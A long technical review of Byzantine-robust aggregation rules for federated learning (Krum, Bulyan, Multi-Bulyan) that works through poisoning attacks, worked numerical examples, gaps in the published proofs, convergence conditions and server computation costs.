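The first three rows come close to the worst case for Krum, because almost half the clients were malicious and the copies multiplied the leeway four- or fivefold. Few operators would expect that share of attackers. But the attack also worked when fewer than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine and the copies increased Krum's leeway by only a third, so the √d factor seems to cause most of the damage. El Mhamdi and colleagues also say that a single Byzantine client is enough to make training with these rules produce useless models. The calculation supports a leeway of √d · σ for one attacker, but the smallest group they tested had five.

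Brute's success is harder to interpret because its tests were easier. It ran with 11 clients, each using 256 images per batch instead of 83 on MNIST or 128 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the larger batches and the lack of any gain from copies together cut the limit on γ to about a ninth of Krum's. Brute also failed on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate of 0.5, and on MNIST with the maximum norm, where 50 rounds of the modified attack ruined training under all three rules for at least 1,000 rounds.

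### Learning rate, batch size and the missing evidence of convergence

A learning rate of 0.2 lets through only a fifth of the shift that a rate of 1 does, which is consistent with the MNIST results with nine attackers. Lowering the rate is a weak defence, though, because it also slows honest progress. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe training at the lower rate as "uselessly slower".

Larger batches are a better remedy in principle because they reduce σ, and therefore the attacker's leeway, without shrinking the true gradient. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that small batches strengthen the attack, but they report no test that varies only the batch size during the attack.

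*Secure-CHG* (2026) makes a related calculation for the end of training, assuming that honest updates and their noise both shrink towards zero. It argues that a server can then no longer separate attackers from honest clients by ranking distances. The leeway also shrinks under that assumption, so an attacker who hides among the honest updates can do less damage in each round.

The experiments show that Krum and the medoid can yield useless models, but not whether this happens even when training converges as proved. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured only accuracy, not whether the gradient had gone to zero. It is also unclear whether the theorem applied. With 57 clients and f = 27, it requires the typical honest error to be less than 0.5% of the gradient's length, which is hard to achieve with batches of 83 images. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measured the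 ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 steps of training and compared it with what Multi-Krum and Brute (there called MDA) require. It treats violations of these requirements as a weakness that attackers can exploit. Some of the 2018 failures may therefore be cases where the guarantee did not hold.

### What a limit on each coordinate would change

According to El Mhamdi's slides, the attack "breaks the median also", but the 2018 experiments tested the medoid, which selects a whole update. A coordinate-wise median behaves differently. With 30 honest and 27 Byzantine clients, it is the 29th lowest of 57 values. If the Byzantine values are all above the honest ones, this is the second-highest honest value, about 1.6 standard deviations above the honest mean. In the running example, the attacker moves the coordinate by 0.16, compared with 52 under Krum.

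However, it can do this in every coordinate at once, and 10,000 shifts of 0.16 have a combined length of 16. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) classes the median and the trimmed mean as weak because small errors in each coordinate can add up to a total error of order √d. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids that growth by checking for unusual variation in all directions, not only along the coordinate axes, although the proof covers only cases where fewer than one client in twelve is malicious. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) had the narrower aim of keeping the selection by distance and removing the large errors it lets through in single coordinates.

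## How Bulyan works, step by step, 2018

Bulyan keeps Krum's distance-based selection and adds a second stage that works on one coordinate at a time. A poisoned update may still get through the first stage, but in the second the server compares its poisoned value with other clients' values for the same parameter, which makes an error of 100 standard deviations easy to see.

The name continues the joke that began with Krum. Bulyan is a form of the name of Julian, count of Ceuta. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe him as a Byzantine general in north Africa who betrayed the empire, and so was "Byzantine to the Byzantines". Historians know little about him and are not sure he ever served Byzantium. The earliest surviving account of him dates from the ninth century.

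### The algorithm

The server starts with n updates, a value for f and a base rule. It then runs one aggregation as follows.

1. Apply the base rule to the updates that remain, and pick the submitted update closest to the result.
2. Move that update into the selection set.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the selection set holds θ = n − 2f updates.
4. In each coordinate, find the median of the θ selected values and average the β = θ − 2f values nearest to it.

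Krum and the medoid return one of the submitted updates, so step 1 selects that update. Brute and the geometric median return a mixture, so the server selects the update nearest to it. The value of f stays the same in every pass, so when r updates remain, Krum scores each one using its r − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The β values in step 4 can come from different clients in different coordinates, so the output usually doesn't match any client's update.

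At most f members of the selection set are Byzantine. If θ is at least 2f + 1, the honest members are a majority and the median of each coordinate lies within the range of their values. The server then discards the 2f values farthest from the median. A Byzantine value can survive this step only if at least f + 1 honest values are as far from the median or farther, because at most f − 1 of the discarded values can then be Byzantine.

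The requirement n ≥ 4f + 3 follows from the needs of the two stages. The second stage needs at least 2f + 1 selected updates, and Krum needs at least 2f + 3 updates to choose from in every pass. By the last of 2f + 1 passes, 2f updates have already been removed from the pool, so the pool must start with at least 2f + (2f + 3) = 4f + 3.

### One aggregation with eleven clients

Eleven is the smallest number of clients that allows f = 2. It gives θ = 7 and β = 3. Suppose that the model has three parameters and nine honest clients send

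A = (1, 1, 0.1), B = (5, 1, 0.3), C = (1, 4, 0.2)

D = (5, 5, 0.4), E = (3, 0, 0.2), F = (3, 6, 0.1)

G = (0, 3, 0.2), H = (6, 3, 0.4), I = (4, 6, 0.3)

Their average is (3.11, 3.22, 0.24). The two Byzantine clients send

P = (3, 3, −1.3), Q = (50, 50, 50)

Q is a crude outlier. P is close to the honest average in the first two parameters but has the wrong sign in the third. Three parameters are too few to show the √d effect, so the example uses honest updates that differ much more in the first two parameters than in the third. This leaves room for P's error in the third.

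The server makes seven selection passes with Krum. Scores are rounded to whole numbers.

| Pass | Updates left | Neighbours per score | Chosen | Its score | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | P | 72 | C, 76 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | C | 69 | D, 74 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | D | 57 | H, 59 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | E | 46 | B, 52 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | H | 36 | F, 37 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | F | 19 | A, 21 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | A | 5 | G, 5 |

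Krum alone would have stopped after the first pass and returned P, including its poisoned coordinate. Q is never close to being selected. The last pass produces a tie because each score uses only one neighbour, so the two updates closest to each other always have equal scores. Here the server takes the one that comes first.

The selection set is now P, C, D, E, H, F and A, and the server treats each parameter separately.

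| Parameter | Selected values in order | Median | Three nearest | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| 3 | −1.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17 |

Bulyan returns (3, 3.33, 0.17), which is close to the honest average. It keeps P's first two values, which are sound, and drops only its −1.3. A plain average of all eleven updates would have been about (7.4, 7.5, 4.6).

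### What each stage contributes

Selection alone would not have been enough. Averaging the seven selected updates gives 0.01 for the third parameter, so a single poisoned value cancels nearly all of the honest signal. The damage would be worse in a large model. With a million parameters, one attacker's leeway is about 1,000 standard deviations, and averaging 21 selected updates would still leave a shift of about 48 standard deviations.

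Repeating Krum mostly affects when a poisoned update is selected and does not make the selection stricter. With 39 clients, f = 9 and nine Byzantine clients that all send the same poisoned vector, calculations for the 2018 attack show that Krum's first pass will choose a copy if the shift is below about 1.3 · √d · σ. If the shift is larger, the early passes remove honest updates instead, so the nine copies become a growing share of what is left. By the time 21 updates remain, the limit has risen to 3 · √d · σ.

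El Mhamdi and colleagues used the first stage to keep the convergence guarantee of the base rule. Every update it selects has passed through a rule with such a guarantee, and the second stage then ensures that a majority of the selected updates support the value in each coordinate. They therefore present Bulyan as an enhancement of any resilient rule, not as a rule in its own right.

Selection can also increase the attackers' share of the updates. Krum favours updates near the centre, so attackers who know this can place theirs there and push honest updates out. With 39 clients and f = 9, attackers make up 23% of the clients but can make up 43% of the selection set (nine of 21). If all nine are selected and have the same extreme value in one coordinate, the median of the selection set is the second-highest of the 12 honest values. If honest noise is normally distributed, Bulyan's output is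 then off by about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for a plain median over all 39 clients.

Both errors are tiny compared with the error Krum allows, and the second stage seems to provide most of the protection against a single poisoned coordinate. In the eleven-client example, the plain median of all the updates would also have been about as good as Bulyan's answer, at (3, 3, 0.2). Whether the first stage is worth including depends on what it adds to the proofs and on how Bulyan and the plain median compare under other attacks.

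### The counting problem in the published version

The published algorithm runs two more selection passes than Krum allows. It runs θ = n − 2f passes and removes one update in each, so only 2f + 1 updates remain before the last pass, whatever n is. Krum requires at least 2f + 3. El Mhamdi and colleagues state that n ≥ 4f + 3 leaves 2f + 3 updates "for each use" of the base rule, and later rely on 2f + 2 in a proof, but both figures are too high for θ = n − 2f.

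With 2f + 1 updates left, Krum compares each of them with only f − 1 neighbours. If f attackers send identical vectors and all of them are still in the pool, each attacker's neighbours are the other f − 1 copies. The distances between them are zero, so they get the best possible score no matter how far they are from the other updates. With f = 1 there are no neighbours, so every update scores zero and the server's choice depends on the order in which it lists them.

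If both attackers in the example had sent (50, 50, 50), the seventh and last pass would have selected one of the two copies over the three remaining honest updates. Only one copy can be selected this way. In the pass before, 2f + 2 updates remain and each score covers f neighbours, so a copy's score includes its distance to at least one honest update, and a copy very far from the honest updates is not selected.

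Bulyan's inventors later changed the number of updates it selects, though not consistently. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) limits this number to n − 2f − 2, but its proof still uses n − 2f iterations. Damaskinos and colleagues have the same mismatch between their limit for strong resilience and their estimate of computing time. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) states clearly that Bulyan makes n − 2f − 2 passes and then averages the n − 4f − 2 values nearest the median. None of these papers mentions that the 2018 version was different.

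*LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) does mention it. Its method, LiBRA, scores clients on a small summary of how each client's model responds to test inputs instead of on the full update, and one variant is built on Bulyan. The paper uses θ = n − 2f − 2, "two fewer than the published" number, so that every pass has more than 2f + 2 clients to score.

The table compares the two versions.

| Clients | f | Published: θ | Published: β | Published: updates in last pass | Revised: θ | Revised: β | Revised: updates in last pass |
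|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 11 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 39 | 9 | 21 | 3 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 21 |
| 100 | 9 | 82 | 64 | 19 | 80 | 62 | 21 |

The published count is correct for some base rules. Brute needs only 2f + 1 updates, which is exactly the number its last pass would get. The same goes for later variants of Krum that include one more update in each score.

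### How much the miscount matters

The limit on each coordinate still holds, because at most f attackers can get into the selection set and the second stage allows for all f being there. In the altered example, the selection set would hold six honest updates and one copy of (50, 50, 50). In each coordinate, all six honest values are nearer to the median than 50 is, so the three values that the server averages would all be honest.

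The miscount casts doubt on the argument that Bulyan inherits its base rule's convergence guarantee. That argument assumes that Krum could legitimately have chosen each selected update, but Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 updates.

Using the smaller θ fixes this but makes the output less accurate. With exactly 4f + 3 clients, β falls from 3 to 1, so the server outputs the median of the selection set and loses the modest noise reduction it would get from averaging three values. If all f attackers get into the set, honest clients outnumber them by only one, f + 1 to f. If those attackers all send high values, the median is the highest honest value in the set, rather than the second-highest as in the published version. For 39 clients and f = 9, this raises the error from about 1.2 standard deviations to about 1.5.

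A federation can avoid the extreme case by adding clients. Each extra client raises β by one, and with 4f + 4 clients the server averages two values again. Tijani and colleagues added clients in their experiments, sampling 12 per round for Bulyan and its variant and ten for every other rule.

### Multi-Bulyan

When El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui proposed Multi-Bulyan, they objected that Bulyan, like Krum, uses only one client's work per step. This is true of the version with β = 1 and nearly true at the minimum number of clients, but it is overstated for a large federation. With 100 clients and f = 9, Bulyan averages more than 60 values in each coordinate.

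They addressed this by using Multi-Krum as the base rule, so that each pass contributes an average of several updates. The 2019 version did not list the algorithm, and it described the second stage as working on the updates that Multi-Krum picks from one set of scores, which would involve no repetition. El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave the full procedure in the 2021 revision, *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*.

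In each pass, with k updates left, the server computes the Krum scores and records both the winner, which is the update with the lowest score, and the average of the k − f − 2 updates with the lowest scores. It then removes only the winner from the pool, so the other updates can also contribute to later averages. After θ = n − 2f − 2 passes, the server has θ winners and θ averages. In each coordinate, it takes the median of the winners, finds the β averages whose values are nearest to that median, and returns their mean.

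With 39 clients and f = 9, the server makes 19 passes. The first average covers 28 updates and the last covers ten, so each coordinate the server returns draws on at least ten clients, even though β is 1.

In the attack-free test on clothing images, Multi-Bulyan came almost as close to plain averaging as Multi-Krum did. The test used 11 clients, the minimum for f = 2. At that size, ordinary Bulyan with the revised θ would have returned a median of five values.

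The change also weakens the reasoning behind the second stage. Bulyan chooses among individual values, most of them honest, whereas Multi-Bulyan chooses among averages, many of which can include the same poisoned update. Suppose an attacker's update scores well enough in every pass to be included in the average, but never well enough to win and leave the pool. With 39 clients, all 19 averages would then contain it. The median of the winners would be sound, but the average nearest to it would still carry at least 1/28 of the attacker's shift. For a model with a million parameters and a shift of 1,000 standard deviations, that is about 36 standard deviations.

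An attacker may find it difficult to hold such a position through 19 passes, since its score has to stay between the best honest score and the cut-off each time, but the proof for Multi-Bulyan does not rule this out. El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply Bulyan's limit on each coordinate to Multi-Bulyan on the grounds that both rules use a coordinate-wise median, without considering what the averages contain. Their proof also still refers to n − 2f iterations, although their listing has n − 2f − 2.

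### The original test

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan, with Krum as the base rule, against their own attack. They used 30 honest and nine Byzantine clients, and this total of 39 is the minimum for f = 9. By the published formula, Bulyan therefore selected 21 updates and averaged three values per coordinate. They again compared it with Krum, the medoid and an unattacked average of the honest updates.

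| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 1, and 0.2 in a second run | 0.25 |
| Training rounds shown | 500 | 1,000 |
| Krum and the medoid | Failed at 1, very slow at 0.2 | Harmed by the attack |
| Bulyan | Matched the unattacked average | Matched the unattacked average |

The result on MNIST fits the calculation above. In a model with 80,000 parameters, nine colluding clients can shift one coordinate of Krum's output by about 380 standard deviations. If all nine were in Bulyan's selection set, the shift would be about 1.2 standard deviations.

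Averaging three values per coordinate did as well as averaging 30, probably because updates computed from mini-batches of 83 images (MNIST) or 128 (CIFAR-10) are already fairly accurate. In a separate run with no attackers, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that Bulyan needed only 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 to come close to plain averaging.

The experiment shows that Bulyan stops the attack that prompted it, under conditions in which Krum and the medoid do not. It does not show how much of this is due to the repeated selection. The attack puts its whole error into one coordinate, the kind of error that any coordinate-wise rule removes, and El Mhamdi and colleagues did not run the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean alongside Bulyan. They also did not test Bulyan against their variant of the attack for the maximum norm, which adds the same amount to every coordinate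 and which Bulyan's second stage has no obvious way to detect.

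## What Bulyan's proofs guarantee

In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues published proofs of two results about Bulyan. The first limits how far Byzantine clients can shift each coordinate of the output. The second is that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from its base rule, so training converges. The first result holds, although its proof contains an error. The proof of the second has more serious gaps, but a different argument leads to the same conclusion. Neither result needs the repeated selection that distinguishes Bulyan from simpler rules.

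### The limit on each coordinate

The theorem states that for every coordinate i and every honest client k,

E|Bu[i] − g_k[i]| = O(σ/√d)

where Bu is Bulyan's output, g_k is the client's update and σ measures the noise in a whole update. In other words, Bulyan's value for a parameter differs from an honest client's value by about as much as two honest clients differ from each other.

The proof considers any value B that the server averages in coordinate i, and has three steps.

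1. Of the 2f selected values that the server discards, at least f lie on each side of B.
2. If B is Byzantine, at most f − 1 other values are, so each side has at least one honest value. Two honest values therefore bracket B. If B is honest, there is nothing to show.
3. Since B lies between two honest values, it is no farther from client k's value than some two honest values are from each other. The same goes for the average of β such values. Two honest updates are typically a distance of order σ apart as whole vectors, which comes to σ/√d per coordinate.

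Step 1 is not always true. The server chooses the β values by distance from the median, not by rank, so most of the discarded values can be on one side. Suppose n = 11 and f = 2, and in some coordinate the selection set contains the honest values 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and the Byzantine values 15, 15. The median is 10, and the three nearest values are 10, 10 and 15. Bulyan returns their mean, 11.7, which is higher than every honest value in the set.

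The theorem still holds with a larger constant. Bulyan keeps a Byzantine value only if some honest values are at least as far from the median. Because the median lies between honest values, any Byzantine value it keeps lies outside the honest range by at most the width of that range.

The error also disappears if the server discards the f highest and f lowest values instead. *SparseFed* (2021) lists Bulyan with this ordinary trimmed mean as its last step. In the example, the trimmed mean is 6.7. The error also does not arise when β = 1, because the output is then the median.

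The O-notation also hides some dependence on the number of clients. The proof treats the two bracketing clients as a random pair, but they may be the two most extreme. With 30 honest clients and normally distributed noise, the highest and lowest values are on average 4.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for a random pair.

### Where the factor 1/√d comes from

Bulyan's apparent gain in accuracy as models grow depends on what σ means in the bound. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a whole update, and d coordinates share that noise equally, each coordinate has a standard deviation of σ/√d. In the Multi-Bulyan paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use σ for the noise in one coordinate, so the same bound is σ.

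| | Noise in a whole update | Noise in one coordinate | Krum's leeway, one attacker | Bulyan's leeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 notation | σ | σ/√d | About σ | Order σ/√d |
| Multi-Bulyan notation | √d · σ | σ | About √d · σ | Order σ |

Under either convention, Bulyan's output stays close to the spread of the honest workers' values in each coordinate, and it leaves an attacker less leeway than Krum does, by a factor of order √d.

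The last step of the proof also assumes that the noise is spread evenly across coordinates, but the theorem claims the bound for every coordinate. A limit on total noise still allows a few coordinates to be very noisy. Take the earlier example of 10,000 parameters, in which each honest value has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the total noise is 10. If all of that noise were in 100 parameters, spread evenly among them, each would have a standard deviation of 1, ten times what the formula gives. If it were all in one parameter, an attacker could move that parameter about as far under Bulyan as under Krum.

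In practice, honest gradients are likely to vary more in some coordinates than in others. In a language model, for example, the parameters for a rare word receive a gradient only from batches that contain the word. It would be safer to state the theorem with leeway in each coordinate proportional to the standard deviation of the honest gradients there. Bulyan then gives the most protection to parameters whose honest gradients vary little, where Krum would let through an error many times larger than anything an honest client sends.

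Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, object that Bulyan's bound needs a stronger assumption than Krum's. Bulyan's proof assumes the distance between two honest updates is at most a constant, while Krum's allows it to grow as √d. They argue that under Krum's assumption, Bulyan's error also grows as √d.

The objection holds for the error of the whole vector. With 39 clients and f = 9, Bulyan's worst-case error is about 1.2 standard deviations per coordinate. In the example with 10,000 parameters, an error of that size in every coordinate has a length of 12. Krum allows a shift of up to about 13 in a single coordinate. The two errors are similar in length, but Krum's can all be in one parameter, while Bulyan's must be spread thinly over many. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the defence against the 2018 attack, but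 it does mean that the theorem offers little protection against an attacker who shifts many coordinates slightly.

Better protection is possible in principle. If the noise variance is at most σ² in every direction and a fraction ε of the clients is Byzantine, Zhu and colleagues report that the median and the trimmed mean can both have an error of order σ√(εd), where d is the number of model parameters. The best methods reduce the attackers' contribution to the error to order σ√ε, which does not depend on d.

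### Does Bulyan inherit convergence?

Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from its base rule. Each selected update was the base rule's choice in some pass, so its expected value lies within ‖g‖ · sin α of the true gradient g. Bulyan averages β of these updates, and by the triangle inequality their average lies within the same distance. This resilience implies convergence by Blanchard and colleagues' theorem.

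A close reading suggests several problems with this argument. The most basic is that Bulyan does not average β whole updates. It chooses β values separately for each coordinate, and these can come from different clients. Such a mixture can be farther from the gradient than any of the updates it draws on. Suppose that the true gradient is (0, 0, 0, 10) and the selection set is

(1, 1, 0, 10), (1, 0, 1, 10), (0, 1, 1, 10)

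Each update makes an angle of 8.0° with the gradient. Their average is at 6.6°, but their coordinate-wise median, (1, 1, 1, 10), is at 9.8°. With seven clients, f = 1 and the revised number of passes, Bulyan also returns a coordinate-wise median of three updates. El Mhamdi and colleagues say in their introduction that Bulyan's angle is never larger than the base rule's, but this example contradicts that claim for individual updates.

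The proof also wrongly assumes that resilience limits the average distance between the base rule's output and the gradient g, which the triangle inequality step requires. Resilience limits only the distance between the expected output and g, and this can be small even when individual outputs are far from g. For example, an honest client's update has an expected value of exactly g, but a typical update is some distance away because of mini-batch noise.

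Finally, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrongly describe the updates chosen in successive passes as independent and identically distributed. Each choice changes what the next pass can choose from. Expectations can be averaged without independence, but Krum's theorem assumes that the honest updates in the pool are an unbiased random sample. That assumption fails after the first pass, because Krum has removed an update from near the centre.

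The theorem's requirement also becomes stricter as the pool shrinks. With 39 clients and f = 9, the gradient must be at least 18.3 times as long as the typical honest error in the first pass. If Bulyan makes n − 2f − 2 passes, only 21 updates remain in the last one, and the minimum ratio rises to 44.6. In the last two passes of the version published in 2018, the formula gives no valid value because its denominator is zero or negative.

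### A more direct route to convergence

The conclusion still holds, because resilience follows from the corrected leeway argument without relying on the base rule. Let M be the largest error among the honest values in a coordinate. The median of the selection set is within M of the true gradient's value. A Byzantine value that the server averages is no farther from the median than some honest value, so it is within 3M of the true value.

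The expected value of M² is at most the sum of the n − f honest variances in that coordinate. Adding up all the coordinates, with σ as the noise in one coordinate, gives

‖E[Bu] − g‖ ≤ 3 · √(n − f) · √d · σ

Bulyan satisfies the first condition of (α, f)-resilience whenever the right-hand side is less than ‖g‖. The second condition, on the moments of the output, holds because no coordinate of the output can exceed three times the largest honest value.

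With 39 clients and f = 9, the coefficient of √d · σ is 16.4, slightly lower than the 18.3 for Krum. When β = 1, the output is the median and the factor of 3 drops out, which leaves 5.5. Xie and colleagues obtained the same coefficient for a plain median of all the updates.

This argument holds however the server picks the selection set, as long as the set has at least 2f + 1 members and at most f of them are Byzantine. The same proof would apply if the server chose the θ updates at random.

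### What selection adds to a plain median

Bulyan's inventors later coined the term "strong Byzantine resilience" for what they believed Bulyan achieves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2021) define it as convergence to a point of zero gradient, with an expected gap of O(1/√d) in every coordinate between the output and some honest gradient. *Supplementary proofs*, the 2019 supplement to *AGGREGATHOR*, gave an earlier definition with only the condition on coordinates. That definition would admit a rule that always returned the (f + 1)th lowest value for each parameter, which lies between honest values but is too low on average.

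Under the same assumptions about noise, the plain coordinate-wise median meets the fuller definition, because Xie and colleagues proved it (α, f)-resilient and it lies between honest values. It needs only about half as many clients as Bulyan. Both *Supplementary proofs* and the Multi-Bulyan paper credit Bulyan's limit on the leeway to its coordinate-wise median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that Multi-Bulyan is "more robust than Krum and the Median", but their theorems support this only for Krum.

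Selection can still help against some attacks. Suppose that nine of 39 clients send enormous positive values. The plain median is then the 20th lowest of the 30 honest values, which is about 0.4 standard deviations too high. It is off by this much in every coordinate, so in the example with 10,000 parameters the total error has a length of about 4. All nine updates would stand out in Krum's distances, and with the revised number of passes Bulyan would select none of them, so its output would not have this bias.

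A careful attacker gets the opposite result. If Krum selects all nine of the attackers' updates, they make up a larger share of the remaining values, and Bulyan's worst error is about three times that of the plain median. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which presents an attack that hides within the spread of honest updates, also notes that selection can increase the attackers' share. *SparseFed* reports that Krum is especially likely to select colluding clients when honest clients' data differ, because the honest updates are far apart while the colluders' are identical.

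Selection therefore removes obvious attackers but can increase the influence of subtle ones. A worst-case guarantee must hold against subtle attackers, so the selection passes do not improve it and can be justified only by experiments.

### How little noise the theorem allows

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan with Krum the same variance condition as Krum alone, so with 39 clients and f = 9, the typical error in an honest client's gradient must again be less than an eighteenth of the true gradient's length. The table gives this factor for federations of other sizes, along with the factor for a plain median and the factor that Krum's theorem would require in the last pass, using the revised number of passes.

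| Clients | f | Krum, and Bulyan as stated | Krum's theorem in Bulyan's last pass | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 2 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 39 | 9 | 18.3 | 44.6 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 19.6 | 44.6 | 9.5 |

Adding clients does not relax the condition. With f fixed at 9, going from 39 to 100 clients slightly raises the stated factor, because the proof adds an error allowance for each honest client. Larger batches make the condition easier to meet, but a factor of 18.3 requires batches about 11 times as large as a factor of 5.5 does.

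*Garfield* (2020) describes a software library for Byzantine-resilient training and comes with a tool that estimates whether a training set-up meets the variance condition. It recommends Bulyan when the model has millions of parameters and the adversary is strong, and discusses the condition as a concern for smaller models. But the condition applies to Bulyan at any model size, so large models should be checked too.

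The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the true threshold may be much lower. *Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how Krum fails when noise is large. The Byzantine clients send the honest mean multiplied by a small negative number. Krum selects this update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and the model takes a small step in the wrong direction. By the same calculation as for the 2018 attack, this works with 39 clients and f = 9 when the gradient is shorter than about 1.3 times the typical honest error. Krum is therefore unsafe when the ratio of gradient length to error is below about 1.3 and provably safe when it is above 18.3, but neither result covers the range in between.

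Training eventually enters that range as the gradient shrinks. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* deals with this by requiring the condition only while the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. It proves that the smallest expected squared gradient over T rounds is then at most

max{τ², O(ln T / √T)}

For Bulyan with 39 clients and f = 9, τ is 18.3 times the noise. This gives Bulyan a convergence rate, which the 2018 paper did not, but it guarantees convergence only down to a fairly high floor.

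If honest clients add a fixed amount of random noise to protect their privacy, no rule can meet the original condition at every model. But in the same paper's experiments, training often reached reasonable accuracy even when the relaxed condition did not hold. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) points out that client momentum, which averages each client's gradients over successive rounds, is another way to reduce the noise.

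Bulyan's theorems compare its output with individual honest updates, so they do not show that 100 clients give a more accurate result than 39. The error rates that Yin and colleagues proved for the median and the trimmed mean include a term that shrinks as the number of clients grows, which Bulyan's theorems lack.

### Good models, speed and the number of attackers

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to keep attackers from steering training to a useless model, but their proofs do not guarantee this. They prove that training converges, though it can still converge to a bad model. They also prove a limit on attackers' leeway in a single aggregation, but do not connect that limit to the quality of the final model. Their evidence on final quality is experimental, and they leave open how an error in one component of the gradient affects the trained model.

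Small errors matter more if they always point the same way. Suppose an attacker shifts a parameter's aggregate by 0.12 in every round, which is 1.2 standard deviations in the example with 10,000 parameters. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves by 12 over 1,000 rounds unless the gradient pulls it back. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically move it by only about 0.3, because they partly cancel out. An attacker who stays within the spread of honest gradients can therefore satisfy Bulyan's limit in every round and still do damage. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes such attacks as a basic weakness of both Krum and Bulyan.

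The proofs do not show that Bulyan trains faster than other rules. The only result on speed is that Multi-Bulyan, without attackers, is slower than plain averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give its relative speed as (n − 2f − 2)/n, while *Supplementary proofs* gives the square root of that. With 39 clients and f = 9, training that takes 100 rounds with plain averaging would take about 205 by the first formula and 143 by the second.

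Bulyan also tolerates fewer attackers than the rules it is meant to improve on. With 39 clients, its guarantees cover at most nine Byzantine clients, compared with 18 for Krum and 19 for the median. All these results assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If they do not, Bulyan's output still stays close to the range of honest values in each coordinate, but that range may be wide enough to let an attacker shift the output much further.

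## What Bulyan costs to run

Bulyan requires more server computation in each training round than averaging does. Clients may also have to train for more rounds, or on larger batches, because the server ignores most of the values they send. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, but it is often small compared with the work of training the model and moving updates over a network. Better engineering can reduce this computation more easily than it can reduce the loss of data.

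### Counting the server's work

Most of the work in Krum is measuring the distance between each pair of updates. Each distance takes d coordinate differences and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the server computes about n²d/2 differences, which is O(n²d). Turning the distances into scores involves only about n² numbers, which is negligible when the model has millions of parameters.

Bulyan applies Krum n − 2f times, but removing an update from the pool doesn't change the distances between the others. The server can compute every distance once and reuse them to rescore the remaining updates in each later pass. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this to show that Bulyan with Krum has the same order of running time as Krum alone. The coordinate-wise stage adds only O(nd) operations on average.

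Take 100 clients with f = 24 and a model with a billion parameters. The server measures 4,950 distances, which takes about 5 × 10¹² coordinate differences. The 52 selection passes then read about 300,000 table entries between them, and the coordinate-wise stage handles 52 values per parameter, or 5.2 × 10¹⁰ in all. A careless implementation that measured the distances again in every pass would need 148,226 of them, about 30 times as many. The penalty is smaller in small federations:

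| Clients | f | Selection passes | Distances, measured once | Distances, measured in every pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 55 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 2 | 7 | 55 | 210 | 3.8 |
| 39 | 9 | 21 | 741 | 8,911 | 12 |
| 100 | 24 | 52 | 4,950 | 148,226 | 30 |

Averaging the same 100 updates takes 10¹¹ additions, about a fiftieth of the number of differences that Krum or Bulyan computes. With n clients, Krum or Bulyan computes about (n − 1)/2 differences for every addition in a plain average, which is three with seven clients and 19 with 39. The coordinate-wise median is also O(nd), although finding a middle value takes several comparisons per number.

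Replacing Krum with a faster base rule would not reduce Bulyan's running time to O(nd). El Mhamdi and colleagues give the general running time as O((n − 2f)C + nd), where C is the time needed to apply the base rule once. An approximate geometric median takes roughly O(nd) time, but the server has to compute a new one in each of the n − 2f passes, so the total is still of order n²d.

Multi-Bulyan does more work in its later passes, because each pass also averages several whole updates. In the example, its 50 passes add up 2,475 updates, which takes 2.5 × 10¹² additions, half the number of coordinate differences. The total cost is still O(n²d). The abstract of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper gives the cost as O(d), "like averaging", which is correct only if n stays fixed. The paper's experimental section gives O(n²d). The abstract is comparing a cost that is linear in the size of the model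 with the cost of defences built on principal component analysis, which tends to be quadratic or worse.

Doubling the number of parameters in a model doubles the computation Krum needs, as it does for averaging. Some later papers overstate this growth. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) says that Krum's computation grows quadratically with the number of parameters as well as the number of clients, and concludes that such defences are infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

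### Memory, arithmetic and the network

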